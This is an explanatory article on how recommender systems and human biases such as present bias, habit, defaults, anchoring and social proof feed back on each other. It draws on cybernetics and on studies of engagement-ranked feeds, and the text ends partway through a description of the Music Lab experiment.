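# Feedback between AI recommendation and human biases, and how technology changes people and culture unintentionally

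## The argument and the ideas it rests on

A recommender is software that chooses or ranks what a person sees, using predictions learned from past behaviour. Recommenders order the posts in a social media feed, the products in an online shop and the videos that follow the one now playing. Chatbots do a similar job when they suggest a purchase or answer a question. The people who use this software make biased choices, and several researchers and critics have argued that the software and the biases can reinforce each other, so that behaviour drifts in a direction nobody intended. They often add that earlier technologies also changed private life and culture without anyone planning it.

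Suppose a woman opens a video app to find a recipe and, on impulse, taps a clip of two strangers arguing in a car park. She would not have listed such a clip among the things she wanted to watch. The app logs the tap and forty seconds of viewing, and the recommender uses them to predict that she will watch similar clips. The next day three of them are near the top of her feed, and she watches two. This strengthens the prediction, so the app shows her more. A few weeks later she opens the app to watch arguments, a habit that neither she nor any engineer decided she should take up.

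Written out, the argument has five steps:

1. Human choices are biased in regular ways.
2. Recommenders learn from those choices.
3. Recommendations influence later choices.
4. Over many repetitions, this circle can move what people do, or what they want, without anyone intending it.
5. Past technologies changed culture and personal life unintentionally, so AI may do so too.

The argument fails if any of steps 1 to 4 is false. If recommendations had little influence on later choices, for instance, it would hardly matter how accurately the software had copied people's biases. Step 4 also covers two outcomes that could produce the same viewing log. The woman may have come to want videos of arguments, which would be a preference shift, a change in what a person wants. Or she may want them no more than before and simply watch whatever is at the top of the screen.

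Step 5 is a separate claim that needs its own evidence, both a historical record of unplanned change and some reason to think that AI resembles the older technologies in relevant ways. Steps 1 to 4 could hold even if step 5 failed, because a feed that retrains on its viewers could strengthen a habit even if radio and television had left personal life unchanged. Step 5 could also hold if steps 1 to 4 failed. Printing had whatever effects it had on culture without a feedback loop of this kind, since a printed book does not adjust to its reader. AI could likewise change how people write or work without altering their preferences through recommendation. The virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier has written about lock-in, in which an early design choice persists because later systems and habits depend on it. Lock-in can happen without a technology learning from its users.

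### Feedback, from thermostats to feeds

Engineers call a circle of causes like the one in the video app a feedback loop, in which a system's output returns as its input. Cybernetics is the study of systems that use feedback to steer themselves, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener named it after the Greek word for steersman. In *The Human Use of Human Beings*, Wiener (1950) described feedback as controlling a machine by its "actual performance rather than its expected performance", and gave the example of an elevator. The outer door should open because the elevator has arrived, not just because someone has sent it to that floor. Otherwise a passenger may step into an empty shaft.

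A thermostat is the standard example of negative feedback, which corrects a deviation. It turns on the heater when the room is colder than the setting, and the heat changes the next temperature reading. Positive feedback enlarges a deviation, as when a microphone is too close to its loudspeaker. The microphone picks up a faint sound from the speaker, the amplifier strengthens it, and the microphone picks it up again. If each pass through this loop multiplies the sound by 1.2, it is about six times as strong after ten passes, but if each pass multiplies it by 0.8, only about a tenth of it is left. The same equipment can therefore howl or stay quiet, depending on whether the multiplier is above or below one. A howl stops growing only when the amplifier reaches its limit.

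Negative feedback can also fail by correcting too strongly. Wiener's example is a gun whose mechanism gives it an extra push whenever it lags behind its aim. If the push is too hard, the gun swings back and forth past the target, and the swings can widen until the system is useless. A correction of *k* times the error leaves an error of (1 − *k*) times the old one. If *k* is 0.5, the error halves every round, but if *k* is 2.5, an error of 10 degrees becomes 15 degrees on the other side, then 22.5 degrees on the original side.

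A recommender has the same working parts as a thermostat:

| Part of the loop | Thermostat | Recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Thermometer | Behaviour logs: clicks, viewing time, replies |
| Controller | Switch that compares reading with setting | Ranking model |
| Actuator | Heater | The feed |
| Controlled system | The room | The person |
| Target | A chosen temperature | As much engagement as possible |

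Engagement here means measured behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes and replies. In a common design, the ranking model estimates how likely the person is to click on each candidate item, keep watching it, like it or reply to it. The model multiplies each estimate by a weight set by the company, adds up the results and sorts the items by their totals. The company logs the person's response and uses it to train the next version of the model. When Twitter published its code in March 2023, Narayanan (2023), in *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, identified it as a standard engagement-prediction algorithm, like those of most major platforms. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, companies tune their feeds for session length, engagement and return visits because these measure attention that they can sell to advertisers.

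The comparison with a thermostat is imperfect. A thermostat stops heating at its set point, but a ranking model that maximises engagement has no amount of viewing at which it starts to show less. Viewers also have aims of their own, unlike a heated room. They can get bored, look for something else or go to bed, and each of these works as negative feedback on the habit. The two kinds of feedback can also run at once. Retraining corrects the model's prediction errors, which is negative feedback, while the resulting recommendations may enlarge the viewer's habit, which is positive feedback. The model's accuracy could therefore improve month after month because the viewer is becoming more predictable.

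### Biases and nudges

A cognitive bias is a systematic tendency to judge inaccurately or to choose against one's own considered aims. The idea became central to behavioural economics, which studies how people actually decide rather than how a perfectly rational person would. Much of it goes back to the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, who argued in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) that people estimate probabilities using heuristics, or mental shortcuts, which are usually helpful but sometimes produce severe errors. They compared this to judging an object's distance by how sharp it looks. Nearer objects tend to look sharper, but relying on sharpness leads people to overestimate distances in haze and underestimate them on a clear day.

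In one of their experiments, participants read short personality sketches, supposedly drawn at random from a group of 100 engineers and lawyers, and estimated the chance that each sketch described an engineer. Some participants heard that the group had 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. By the rules of probability, the odds that a given sketch described an engineer should have been 5.44 times as high for those who heard that engineers were the majority. But both sets of participants gave essentially the same answers, because they went by how much the sketch resembled their picture of an engineer. Even when a sketch contained nothing relevant to either profession, they put the chance at about 50%, whichever mix they had heard about. When they had no sketch, they used the proportions correctly.

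The argument about recommenders depends on these errors being regular. If people's mistakes were random, a program trained on millions of choices would tend to average them out, but when the mistakes lean the same way, the program learns them. However, these experiments concern judgements of probability, and mistakes about base rates don't explain why people tap on videos. The woman with the recipe is a better example of present bias, which means giving immediate rewards more weight than one would when planning ahead, and which needs separate evidence.

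If choices depend on how options appear, whoever arranges the options has some influence over the outcome. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein named this influence in their 2008 book *Nudge*. A nudge is a change in the presentation of options that shifts choices predictably without forbidding any of them or changing prices much. For example, a cafeteria manager can nudge people toward fruit by putting it in front of the chocolate cake, but banning the cake would not be a nudge. Thaler and Sunstein had helpful changes in mind, but the same knowledge can also be used against people. They call the harmful version "sludge", and UChicago News illustrates it with a newspaper that lets readers subscribe with one click but makes them call during limited hours to cancel. Researchers still dispute how large the effects of nudges are. A feed consists almost entirely of arranged options, since some post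 always has to come first.

### From Wiener to human-AI coevolution

Wiener's book already contains something close to a recommender. The Philips company in the Netherlands had built telephone switching equipment that recorded a caller's past calls and gave better service to the connections that person used most. Wiener called this a higher kind of feedback, and he was willing to call it "learning" when returning information changes a system's general method of working. He also assumed that a caller wants to speak to roughly the same few people every week. The argument about recommenders begins without that assumption. If quicker connections led people to ring the same friends more often, the equipment would be helping to produce the pattern it recorded. Wiener did see that a learning machine depends on whom it learns from. He thought bad opponents could more or less ruin a chess machine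 that learned from its games.

Wiener also had political worries. In 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed his earlier book *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* and imagined a *machine à gouverner*, a governing machine that would collect data on markets and opinion and work out the best decisions for the state. Dubarle doubted that it would work soon, partly because people react to each result and so change the rules of the game while it is being played. Wiener thought the machine itself was too crude to be frightening, but he feared that a group of people would use such machines to increase their control over everyone else.

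But he also retold *The Monkey's Paw*, in which a father wishes for money and receives it as compensation for his son's death. The story raises a different worry, that a wish may be granted literally with results nobody wanted. Later writers have taken up both worries, often without separating them. The argument examined here rests only on the second, so it does not require a controller who wants to rule anyone. Brain Pickings (2018) lists Lanier among the people the book influenced, and he has since applied its ideas to platforms that measure their users and adjust what they see.

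In *'Hypernudge'*, the legal scholar Yeung (2016) used ideas from cybernetics to analyse nudging. On the account she uses, any control system gathers information, sets a standard and changes behaviour to meet it. A speed hump is a fixed nudge, so it slows ambulances along with everyone else. Google Maps suggests a route, tracks the car and, if the driver ignores a turn, recalculates from the new position using live traffic data. Yeung calls this a hypernudge, a nudge that software personalises and keeps updating in response to the individual's behaviour and to trends across the population. It also sends data back to the designer for other uses. One change can reach millions of people at once, while a speed hump affects a car or two at a time.

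Yeung's hypernudge has a designer who prefers certain outcomes. So does "big nudging", the combination of big data with nudging that Helbing, Frey and colleagues warned about in *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* (*Scientific American*, 2017; German original 2015). They expected attempts to steer opinion to fail, because society is too complex for anyone to know in advance which push will do good. They suggested, for example, that fitness bracelets from health insurers might reduce heart disease but lead to more hip operations. This is in slight tension with their claim that platforms already control people remotely with growing success, but the two can be reconciled, because influence may be strong and still miss its goal.

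Their account of side effects comes closest to describing the feedback loop between recommendations and biases. They argue that personalized suggestions reinforce local trends through repetition, until people mostly get their own opinions back and society splits into groups that no longer understand each other. The article is a manifesto and offers little evidence for this claim. It cites the growing distance between Democrats and Republicans in the United States but doesn't separate the effect of feeds from other causes.

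Yeung uses route guidance as an example of a hypernudge, while Thaler uses it as an example of a good nudge, as Helbing and colleagues report. The driver switches it on, enters the destination and picks among several routes. With a feed tuned for engagement, the company chooses the goal. But even when users choose the goal and no one is biased or manipulated, the results can be unplanned. Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI coevolution* that directions that make sense for each driver can cause chaos when too many drivers receive the same ones. They cite a traffic simulation in which navigation services could increase travel time and carbon dioxide emissions once the share of drivers using them passed a threshold.

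Pedreschi and colleagues define human-AI coevolution as a process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other, and they propose it as a field of study. People's choices become training data for a recommender, which influences their later choices, and those choices are used in the next round of training. They accept that technology and society have always shaped each other, for example through the press, radio and television, and that librarians and friends made recommendations long before software did. They argue that AI deserves separate study because it makes recommendations more widespread, more persuasive, more fully recorded and quicker to adapt, and makes the resulting interactions more complex. These differences are a reason to study the loop closely, but they don't show that it does harm, and Pedreschi and colleagues say researchers still need to find out whether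 recommenders amplify or reduce bad collective outcomes.

An earlier version of *Human-AI Coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2023) sorts the possible effects into four levels: individual users, items such as posts or products, the model itself, and the system as a whole. The paper describes a simulation of predictive policing that shows why it helps to distinguish these levels. Software sends officers to the districts where it predicts the most crime. The officers find crimes there, partly because that is where they are looking, and their reports become new data for the software. Over time the simulated distribution of crime departs from the historical record. The loop can therefore distort the model's estimate of crime without changing how much crime people commit.

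Only a few studies follow the whole feedback loop. Most measure one part of it, such as the effect of recommendations on what people click, partly because researchers lack the data to do more. Pedreschi and colleagues explain that researchers can typically see what users chose at one moment but not what the recommender had shown them just before, and do not know how often platforms retrain their models. They call for studies that record the recommendations, the users' reactions, and the subsequent retraining each time the loop repeats. Large platforms own most of that data and rarely release it. An outside researcher with only viewing records could see the woman's habit grow but could not tell how much of the growth came from the feed.

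## What recommenders learn from impulsive behaviour

The company that runs the woman's video app has records that outside researchers lack, including every clip it showed her. But even complete records wouldn't show whether she wanted to watch the arguments or just kept tapping on them. Most recommenders treat what people choose as evidence of what they want, an assumption economists call revealed preference.

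Engagement is a convenient target for recommenders because it can be measured. A company may want to keep its users entertained, but *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* points out that this goal is too vague to determine which post a particular person should see next. The predicted chance of a click is precise enough to rank posts. X, formerly Twitter, still ranks its For You feed by predicted engagement, although PPC Land's *X exposes algorithm secrets* reports that a neural network has replaced the older hand-made rules in the code the company released in January 2026.

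### A model with two selves

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that a platform that sought only its users' welfare would still have trouble learning what they want from their impulsive behaviour. Critics often blame this problem on platforms' reliance on advertising. The paper compares the well-meaning platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that someone would move the bowl out of reach, and the host can't tell which from the empty bowl. The host could probably refill a bowl of salad without this worry, because people rarely eat salad on impulse.

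Their model splits the user into two selves. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen. The reflective self looks ahead, and it also decides whether to open the app in the first place. Four numbers describe the situation:

- *p* is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".
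- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self is still interested.
- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while its interest lasts.
- *W* is what the same amount of time would be worth elsewhere.

A session has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is still interested. The user always sees one item, then a second with probability *q*, a third with probability *q*², and so on, so the expected number of items is 1 + *q* + *q*² + … = 1/(1 − *q*). Each item is worth *v* − *W* once the lost time is subtracted.

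Then the reflective self has had enough, but it can close the app only when the impulsive self lets go. The user sees one unwanted item with probability *p*, a second with probability *p*², and so on, which adds up to *p*/(1 − *p*) items. These have no value to the reflective self, and each still costs *W* in time. Adding the two phases gives the expected session length, *T*, and the expected welfare, *S*:

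*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If the second formula comes out negative, the reflective self stays away from the app, and *T* and *S* are both zero.

Suppose that *v* is 2, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.9, so the user wants ten items on average. The platform then tries out more and more moreish content:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Items watched (*T*) | Welfare (*S*) |
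|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 10/11 (about 0.91) | 20 | 0 |
| Above 10/11 | 0 | 0 |

Session length doubles while the benefit to the user disappears. A team that judged its feed by session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, among content that differs only in moreishness, whatever produces the longest sessions always leaves the user with zero welfare. They suggest this may be why some people who announce they are deleting an account were among the platform's heaviest users.

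Now suppose that the platform improves its content instead. Moreishness stays at zero, and *q* rises from 0.9 to about 0.947 because the items hold the user's considered interest for longer. The session again grows to 19 items, but welfare also grows to 19, whereas it was 1 in the previous case. The platform records 19 items in both cases, so it cannot tell from session length alone which kind of change it has made.

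A video that is harder to stop watching may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises along with *p* in the same example, from 2 when *p* is zero towards 3 as *p* approaches 1, welfare now increases at first, from 10 to a peak of about 14.7, when *p* is roughly 0.68 and the user watches about 12 items. A platform that maximises session length would raise *p* further, to about 0.95, where the user would watch more than 29 items and gain nothing from them.

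Engagement can be a misleading measure of welfare even when users don't act on impulse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it must either be more moreish or hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. An example of the second case is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With *p* at zero, ten items worth 2 each give a welfare of 10, while twenty items worth 1.4 each give only 8. But if nothing on a platform is very moreish and all its items are about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising welfare.

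The model draws each item independently, so watching one argument doesn't make another more likely to appear, and its users never form habits. It therefore shows how a platform can misread a person, but studying the feedback loop requires models in which preferences change. It also assumes that the reflective self correctly predicts how much a typical visit will be worth, which seems too optimistic about most phone users.

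The most debatable step is that Kleinberg and colleagues count the reflective self's preferences as the person's "actual" ones and treat the impulsive self as an obstacle. This is a value judgement, and someone who thinks idle pleasure is also part of a good life could object. If each unwanted item in the first example gave one unit of pleasure, that would exactly offset the value of the time spent on it, and welfare would stay at 10 however long the session lasted.

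### Why more data may not help

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) extends the argument beyond feeds with an imagined "smart" pantry that tracks what its owner eats and restocks itself. The owner cannot resist Doritos and used to keep only a few small bags at home. The pantry records how quickly the owner eats them and orders bigger bags, then more of them. It predicts what the owner will eat very accurately, and a longer record would improve its predictions, but the record contains nothing about the owner's wish to eat less.

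They call this an inversion problem. The goal depends on a mental state, such as a preference, that isn't in the data, so the designer has to work backwards to it from behaviour. A submarine crew does something similar with sonar. The instruments record only how long an echo takes to return, but the crew can convert that delay into a distance because physics explains how temperature, pressure and salinity affect the speed of sound. To infer wants from clicks, a designer would need an equally exact theory of how wants produce clicks. Psychological theories mostly predict the direction of an effect rather than its size. They suggest, for instance, that people stereotype more when they act automatically, but not how much to correct the click data for this.

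People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Researchers measured this tendency by tracking readers' eyes, so search engines could partly correct for it by giving less weight to clicks that a result owed to its position. The same problem affects software trained on experts' decisions. Kleinberg et al. cite research suggesting that radiologists may make up to 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the beginning. A program that learns to predict their diagnoses will also learn the ones they make when tired.

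These errors are systematic, so averaging does not remove them. Random errors also cause trouble, because averaging over millions of people can show how many like opera without showing which ones. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies a recommender designed only to give each person what they prefer. The population has a majority taste and a minority taste, and the recommender gets one unreliable signal from each person. If the signals are pure noise, its best guess for everyone is the majority's content, so nobody gets the minority's.

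When signals are neither perfect nor pure noise, the share of people who receive minority content depends on the errors. Suppose that 20% of people have the minority taste and the errors follow the same bell curve for both groups. If the standard deviation of the errors (their typical size) is half the distance between the two groups' average signals, only about 16% of people receive minority content. If it equals that distance, only about 6% do.

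Haupt also shows that, with other patterns of error, the share of the population receiving minority content could be anywhere from zero to twice the minority's size. The paper's claim that symmetric errors never push this share above the minority's size is too strong. If 20% of people have the minority taste and a binary signal is right 90% of the time for both groups, it would correctly identify 18% of the population as having the minority taste and wrongly add another 8%, so 26% would receive minority content. Noise therefore does not always push recommendations towards the mainstream.

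### Quick clicks and slow choices on Facebook

If impulsive behaviour misleads recommenders, it should mislead those trained on quick decisions more than those trained on careful ones. Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automating Automaticity* using favouritism towards one's own group, which psychologists find is stronger when people act without thinking.

The researchers began with two online experiments. Participants chose four films from a list of 42, each recommended by a stranger whose name suggested a race and gender. The names were assigned at random, so differences between the films could not explain any effect of a name. Some participants had five minutes and a clock that showed milliseconds, while others had fifteen minutes and a clock that showed only minutes.

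In the first experiment, with 981 people, participants chose about 18% of the films that someone from another group had recommended. For films recommended by someone from their own group, the rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when they had plenty of time and 3.1 points higher when they were rushed. The second experiment, with 753 white men, found no significant favouritism in either condition, and the estimated effect was slightly smaller under time pressure.

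Agan and colleagues then trained ranking software on the choices. In the second experiment, the software placed films from a participant's own group 3.3 places higher on average when trained on rushed choices and 1.9 places higher when trained on unhurried ones, even though the choices themselves showed no clear bias. This is partly because the software averages over similar cases, which removes noise but leaves any small, consistent bias. Sorting then enlarges the bias. For example, if two sets of otherwise identical films have predicted click rates of 18% and 17%, every film in the first set ranks above every film in the second.

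The researchers next examined two of Facebook's own rankings. News Feed orders friends' posts, which people scroll through quickly. People You May Know suggests new friends. In a separate survey of 300 people, users reported thinking more carefully about whom to add than about which posts to react to. For the main audit, American participants shared their screens during a video call. Interviewers recorded the first 60 posts and the apparent race of each post's author, and participants rated how much they wanted to see each post.

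| Audit | Participants | Advantage for own group |
|---|---|---|
| US, News Feed | 662 | 1.19 places (standard error 0.21) |
| US, People You May Know | 436 | None detected; more than 0.19 places ruled out |
| India, News Feed | 200 | 1.11 places (standard error 0.40) |
| India, People You May Know | Part of the same study | About 0.2 places, not distinguishable from zero |

The groups were racial in the United States, and Hindus and Muslims in India. The estimates compare posts that participants said they equally wanted to see, so the advantage doesn't simply reflect a preference for posts from one's own group. Participants gave posts from their own group and from other groups similar ratings. In the American sample, an advantage of one place out of 60 was enough to rank posts from a participant's own group in the least wanted quarter about as high as other groups' posts in the next quarter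 up.

Agan and colleagues also recorded the last ten posts that some participants had reacted to or commented on. People's own group accounted for 44.7% of the posts they rated most highly, 50.5% of the first ten that Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of those they had interacted with. The researchers call this a "double penalty", because the ranking favours people's own group and their reactions then favour it again. If Facebook trains on those reactions, the next ranking could favour their own group even more, but the audit covered only one point in time and could not test this.

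The comparison is limited because ranking friends' posts and suggesting new friends are different jobs, which could differ in bias for reasons unrelated to speed. Outsiders also don't know exactly which behaviour Facebook trains each system on. The film experiments isolate the effect of haste much better, but only one of the two found that people made more biased choices when rushed.

Participants might also have hidden a preference for their own group. Agan and colleagues reply that nobody told participants the study was about race, and that none of the 50 people they asked guessed it. They add that dishonest ratings should also have distorted the results for People You May Know. This second reply is less convincing, because the interviewers asked how familiar each person suggested by People You May Know was, and people have less reason to answer that question dishonestly.

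### What people say they want

Researchers and companies can ask people for their stated preferences and compare these with engagement. Meta has asked randomly chosen viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video service, how well a video matched their interests. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), when its earlier rules for inferring interests identified a video as a match, viewers agreed 48.3% of the time.

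Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, made a more detailed comparison on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users and collected the top ten tweets from each person's engagement-based feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated the tweets in mixed order, outside the feed. The chronological set provided a baseline, since a feed full of angry tweets might only show that its owner follows angry people.

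The engagement-based ranking selected angrier and more partisan tweets than the chronological one. Expressed anger was 0.47 standard deviations higher, and 0.75 higher among political tweets alone. Partisanship and hostility towards the other political side were each 0.24 higher. Participants also said these tweets made them feel worse about the other side, by 0.17 standard deviations.

Overall, though, users rated the feed's tweets very slightly higher than the chronological ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had also found that the engagement-based feed kept people on the platform for longer. Engagement was therefore a fair guide to what people wanted on most subjects. It clearly differed from what they said they wanted only for political tweets, where they rated Twitter's selection 0.18 standard deviations lower.

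Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by stated preference and kept the top ten. This version contained less anger and less partisan content than Twitter's, but almost all of the reduction in partisan content came from removing tweets by the other political side. Hostility towards the reader's own side decreased, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same.

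Agan and colleagues found the reverse for race and religion, where ranking by stated preference would have shown people fewer posts from their own group. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be partly deliberate, so giving people time to think does not remove it. But they had only about twenty tweets per person, about half of which had already been selected by engagement. A larger pool might have contained more civil tweets from the other side that people would have been glad to read.

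Some kinds of engagement may reflect people's values much better than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values that 715 American users of X said they held in the autumn of 2024, such as tradition or caring for others, with the values that a language model identified in posts. The accounts people followed tended to match their values (an average correlation of 0.30). The posts that the ranking promoted from those accounts tended slightly against their values (−0.15), and this mismatch was larger for Democrats than for Republicans.

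Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, but replies did not, perhaps because people often reply to argue. In the code Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest a loop in which people argue with posts they dislike and therefore see more of them. They have not tested this causally, and they had individual engagement records for only 149 participants.

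All of these comparisons rest on the disputable assumption that what people say is a better guide to what they want than what they choose. Economists have traditionally trusted choices over surveys, because people lose nothing by answering a survey inaccurately and their answers often predict their behaviour poorly. People may say they want serious news because it makes them sound thoughtful, or forget in an interview how much they enjoyed something silly the night before.

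Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to look good by asking young American adults to arrange a news feed for an imaginary person. Participants chose news from more reliable sources than those in a feed built for engagement, and considered the result more satisfying. But the final sample had only 20 people, and the researchers deliberately excluded people whose own stated and revealed preferences agreed. Some of the pressure may also have remained, since people can want to seem responsible when choosing for someone else.

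Stated preferences can be honest but incomplete. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) compared the interests listed by 698 users of a news service with what they clicked on. For 77% of users, the category they clicked on most was among their listed interests, but the lists missed much of the variety in what they read. A recommender that strictly followed the lists would have withheld stories that people chose to read and may well have been glad to find.

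A gap between clicks and survey answers therefore doesn't show which is wrong. Kleinberg et al. accept that true preferences can't be measured, and they use "preferences" to mean what people would choose if they deliberated more. Choices made in advance are evidence that depends less on what people say. If the woman with the recipe set a limit on her own viewing, that would be better evidence of her wishes than her taps or her survey answer. Experiments on self-control and phone use have given people this kind of choice.

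## How recommendations act on human biases

*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) reports an experiment in which smartphone users could set daily time limits that were hard to override. Although nobody paid them to use the limits, 78% set ones strict enough to cut them off, and kept using them into the final weeks of the experiment. People who restrict themselves like this evidently expect to give in to temptation. An app can exploit that weakness, along with other tendencies such as inertia and a liking for whatever is popular.

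### Present bias and habit

The researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and recorded their screen time. They focused on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers, which participants found especially tempting. They offered the limits to a random part of the sample. Separately, they chose people at random to earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks.

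The payments cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, people used the apps 19 minutes less per day than the control group for three weeks, and 12 minutes less for the three weeks after that. This is what one would expect if using an app today increases the wish to use it tomorrow. Participants had predicted the lasting effect quite accurately. They also knew about the payments three weeks ahead, and weakening the habit early would have made the money easier to earn, but they barely cut down in that time. Allcott and colleagues conclude that people are aware of the habit but mostly ignore it when deciding how much to use their phones.

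The limits cut use by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to give up an average of $4.20 to have the limits for three weeks. This is good evidence of present bias, because people planning ahead chose to use less than they otherwise would have. People in the control group also repeatedly underestimated their future use by about six minutes a day, even after the researchers reminded them of their past use.

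Habit makes the long-run effect larger than 22 minutes, because a person who uses an app less this month also wants it less next month. In a simplified version of the model, each minute of steady daily use adds *h* minutes through habit. Cutting *d* minutes then removes another *hd*, then *h*²*d*, and so on, for a total of *d*/(1 − *h*). Allcott and colleagues estimate that removing self-control problems would eventually reduce use by 48 minutes a day, or 31% of participants' initial use. With *d* = 22, this corresponds to an *h* of about 0.54. Because *h* is below one, this positive feedback increases use but levels off.

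The 31% estimate depends on the model's assumptions, such as a linear relation between price and use. Participants volunteered through Facebook and Instagram advertisements at the beginning of the coronavirus pandemic, and they set limits that matched their own ideal with guidance from the surveys. Allcott and colleagues expect that limits offered without this help would have had less effect. An earlier, smaller experiment by Hoong (2021) also found significant self-control problems. A policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), also called *Digital addiction*, draws on the same experiment, so it is not a replication.

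The experiment didn't change what any feed showed, so we can't tell from it how much of the 31% is due to recommendations. It does show a weakness that an app could act on. According to *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), one common account of problematic use is that notifications and app icons become cues that trigger the habit automatically. The paper also cites Reinecke and Hofmann's finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with another important goal.

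### Defaults and the top of the list

A default is what happens when a person does nothing. On a video service with autoplay, the default is another episode. Endless scrolling is similar because the page has no natural stopping point. A bill that the American senator Josh Hawley introduced in 2019 would have banned both features. It would also have limited social media apps to 30 minutes a day unless the user changed the setting, so inertia would have limited use instead of prolonging it.

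Defaults are among the better-supported nudges. *A meta-analytic cognitive framework of nudge and sludge* puts their average effect at 0.58 standard deviations, but this is based on only 14 estimates, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.17 to 1.00. There is much less evidence about autoplay in particular. *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors* (Schaffner et al., 2025) found that turning autoplay off reduced daily viewing and session length among 76 American Netflix users. The participants disagreed about whether autoplay did more harm than good. A study this small, on one service, is limited evidence about video apps in general, and it did not test endless scrolling.

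The order in which items are listed has a clearer effect. The National Bureau of Economic Research, an American research organisation, sends economists a weekly email listing its new papers in an essentially random order. Feenberg and colleagues (2017) reported in *It's Good to Be First* that readers were about 30% more likely to view, download and cite the paper at the top, even though economists reading about their own field might seem hard to influence this way.

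A top position may win an item attention without making people like it more. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2018) used data from the travel site Expedia, which had shown some customers hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether customers clicked on it, but once they had clicked, it did not affect whether they booked. Hotel customers look at the price and photographs before paying, so they can still reject a highly ranked hotel. Short videos involve hardly any second decision, because by the time viewers have judged the clip at the top of their feed, they have watched part of it and the app has logged the viewing.

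### Anchoring on a predicted rating

Some recommenders display their predictions, for example by telling a viewer that she will probably give a film four stars. The number can become an anchor, pulling her own judgement towards it. In their 1974 paper, Tversky and Kahneman showed that even an irrelevant number can have this effect. They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants and then asked what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. When the wheel stopped at 10, the median answer was 25%, and when it stopped at 65, the median was 45%.

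In *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013) report three laboratory experiments with television programmes and jokes. They showed participants deliberately altered predicted ratings, then asked for the participants' own ratings straight after the programme or joke. The participants' ratings moved towards the altered predictions, and larger alterations produced larger shifts. The effect depended on how reliable participants thought the system was, so they were not just echoing any number they had seen.

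These were laboratory experiments, but the basic result has held up fairly well. *You Know What You Will Like* (2026), a study of the film site MovieLens, treats the influence of displayed predictions on ratings as an established problem with rating data, and cites a 2003 experiment by Cosley and colleagues. It is less clear whether the predictions change how much viewers like a programme or only how they use the rating scale. A viewer who gives four stars instead of three may have enjoyed the programme more, or may have enjoyed it just the same and used the prediction to decide what "three" and "four" mean.

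When a predicted rating influences the rating a viewer gives, the altered rating goes back to the recommender as data. Suppose a viewer would give a film 3 stars on her own, but the system predicts 4 and her rating moves 30% of the way to the prediction. She reports 3.3. The prediction was off by a whole star, but the measured error is only 0.7, so the system looks more accurate than it is.

If the next prediction repeats her rating, the error shrinks to 0.3 stars, then to 0.09, and soon disappears. But if the system adds a constant error of *b* stars to each new prediction, and people move a fraction *a* of the way to its predictions, the total error settles at *b*/(1 − *a*). With *b* at one star and *a* at 0.3, that is about 1.4 stars. Anchoring of this strength can therefore preserve and enlarge a bias the system already has, but by itself it doesn't make the error grow without limit.

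Many feeds don't display a predicted rating, so anchoring matters more for shops and film sites than for the woman's video app, which shows her the next clip without one.

### Social proof

Feeds often show how many people have liked or shared a post. Social proof is the tendency to treat other people's choices as a sign of what is good. The best-known test of it is the Music Lab experiment, which Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006 as *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They set up a website where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download them for free.

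The site assigned some visitors to a group that saw only the names of the songs and bands. This group's downloads served as a measure of each song's appeal. The site assigned each of the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. All eight worlds started with the same songs and every count at zero, so differences between them had to come from social influence and chance.

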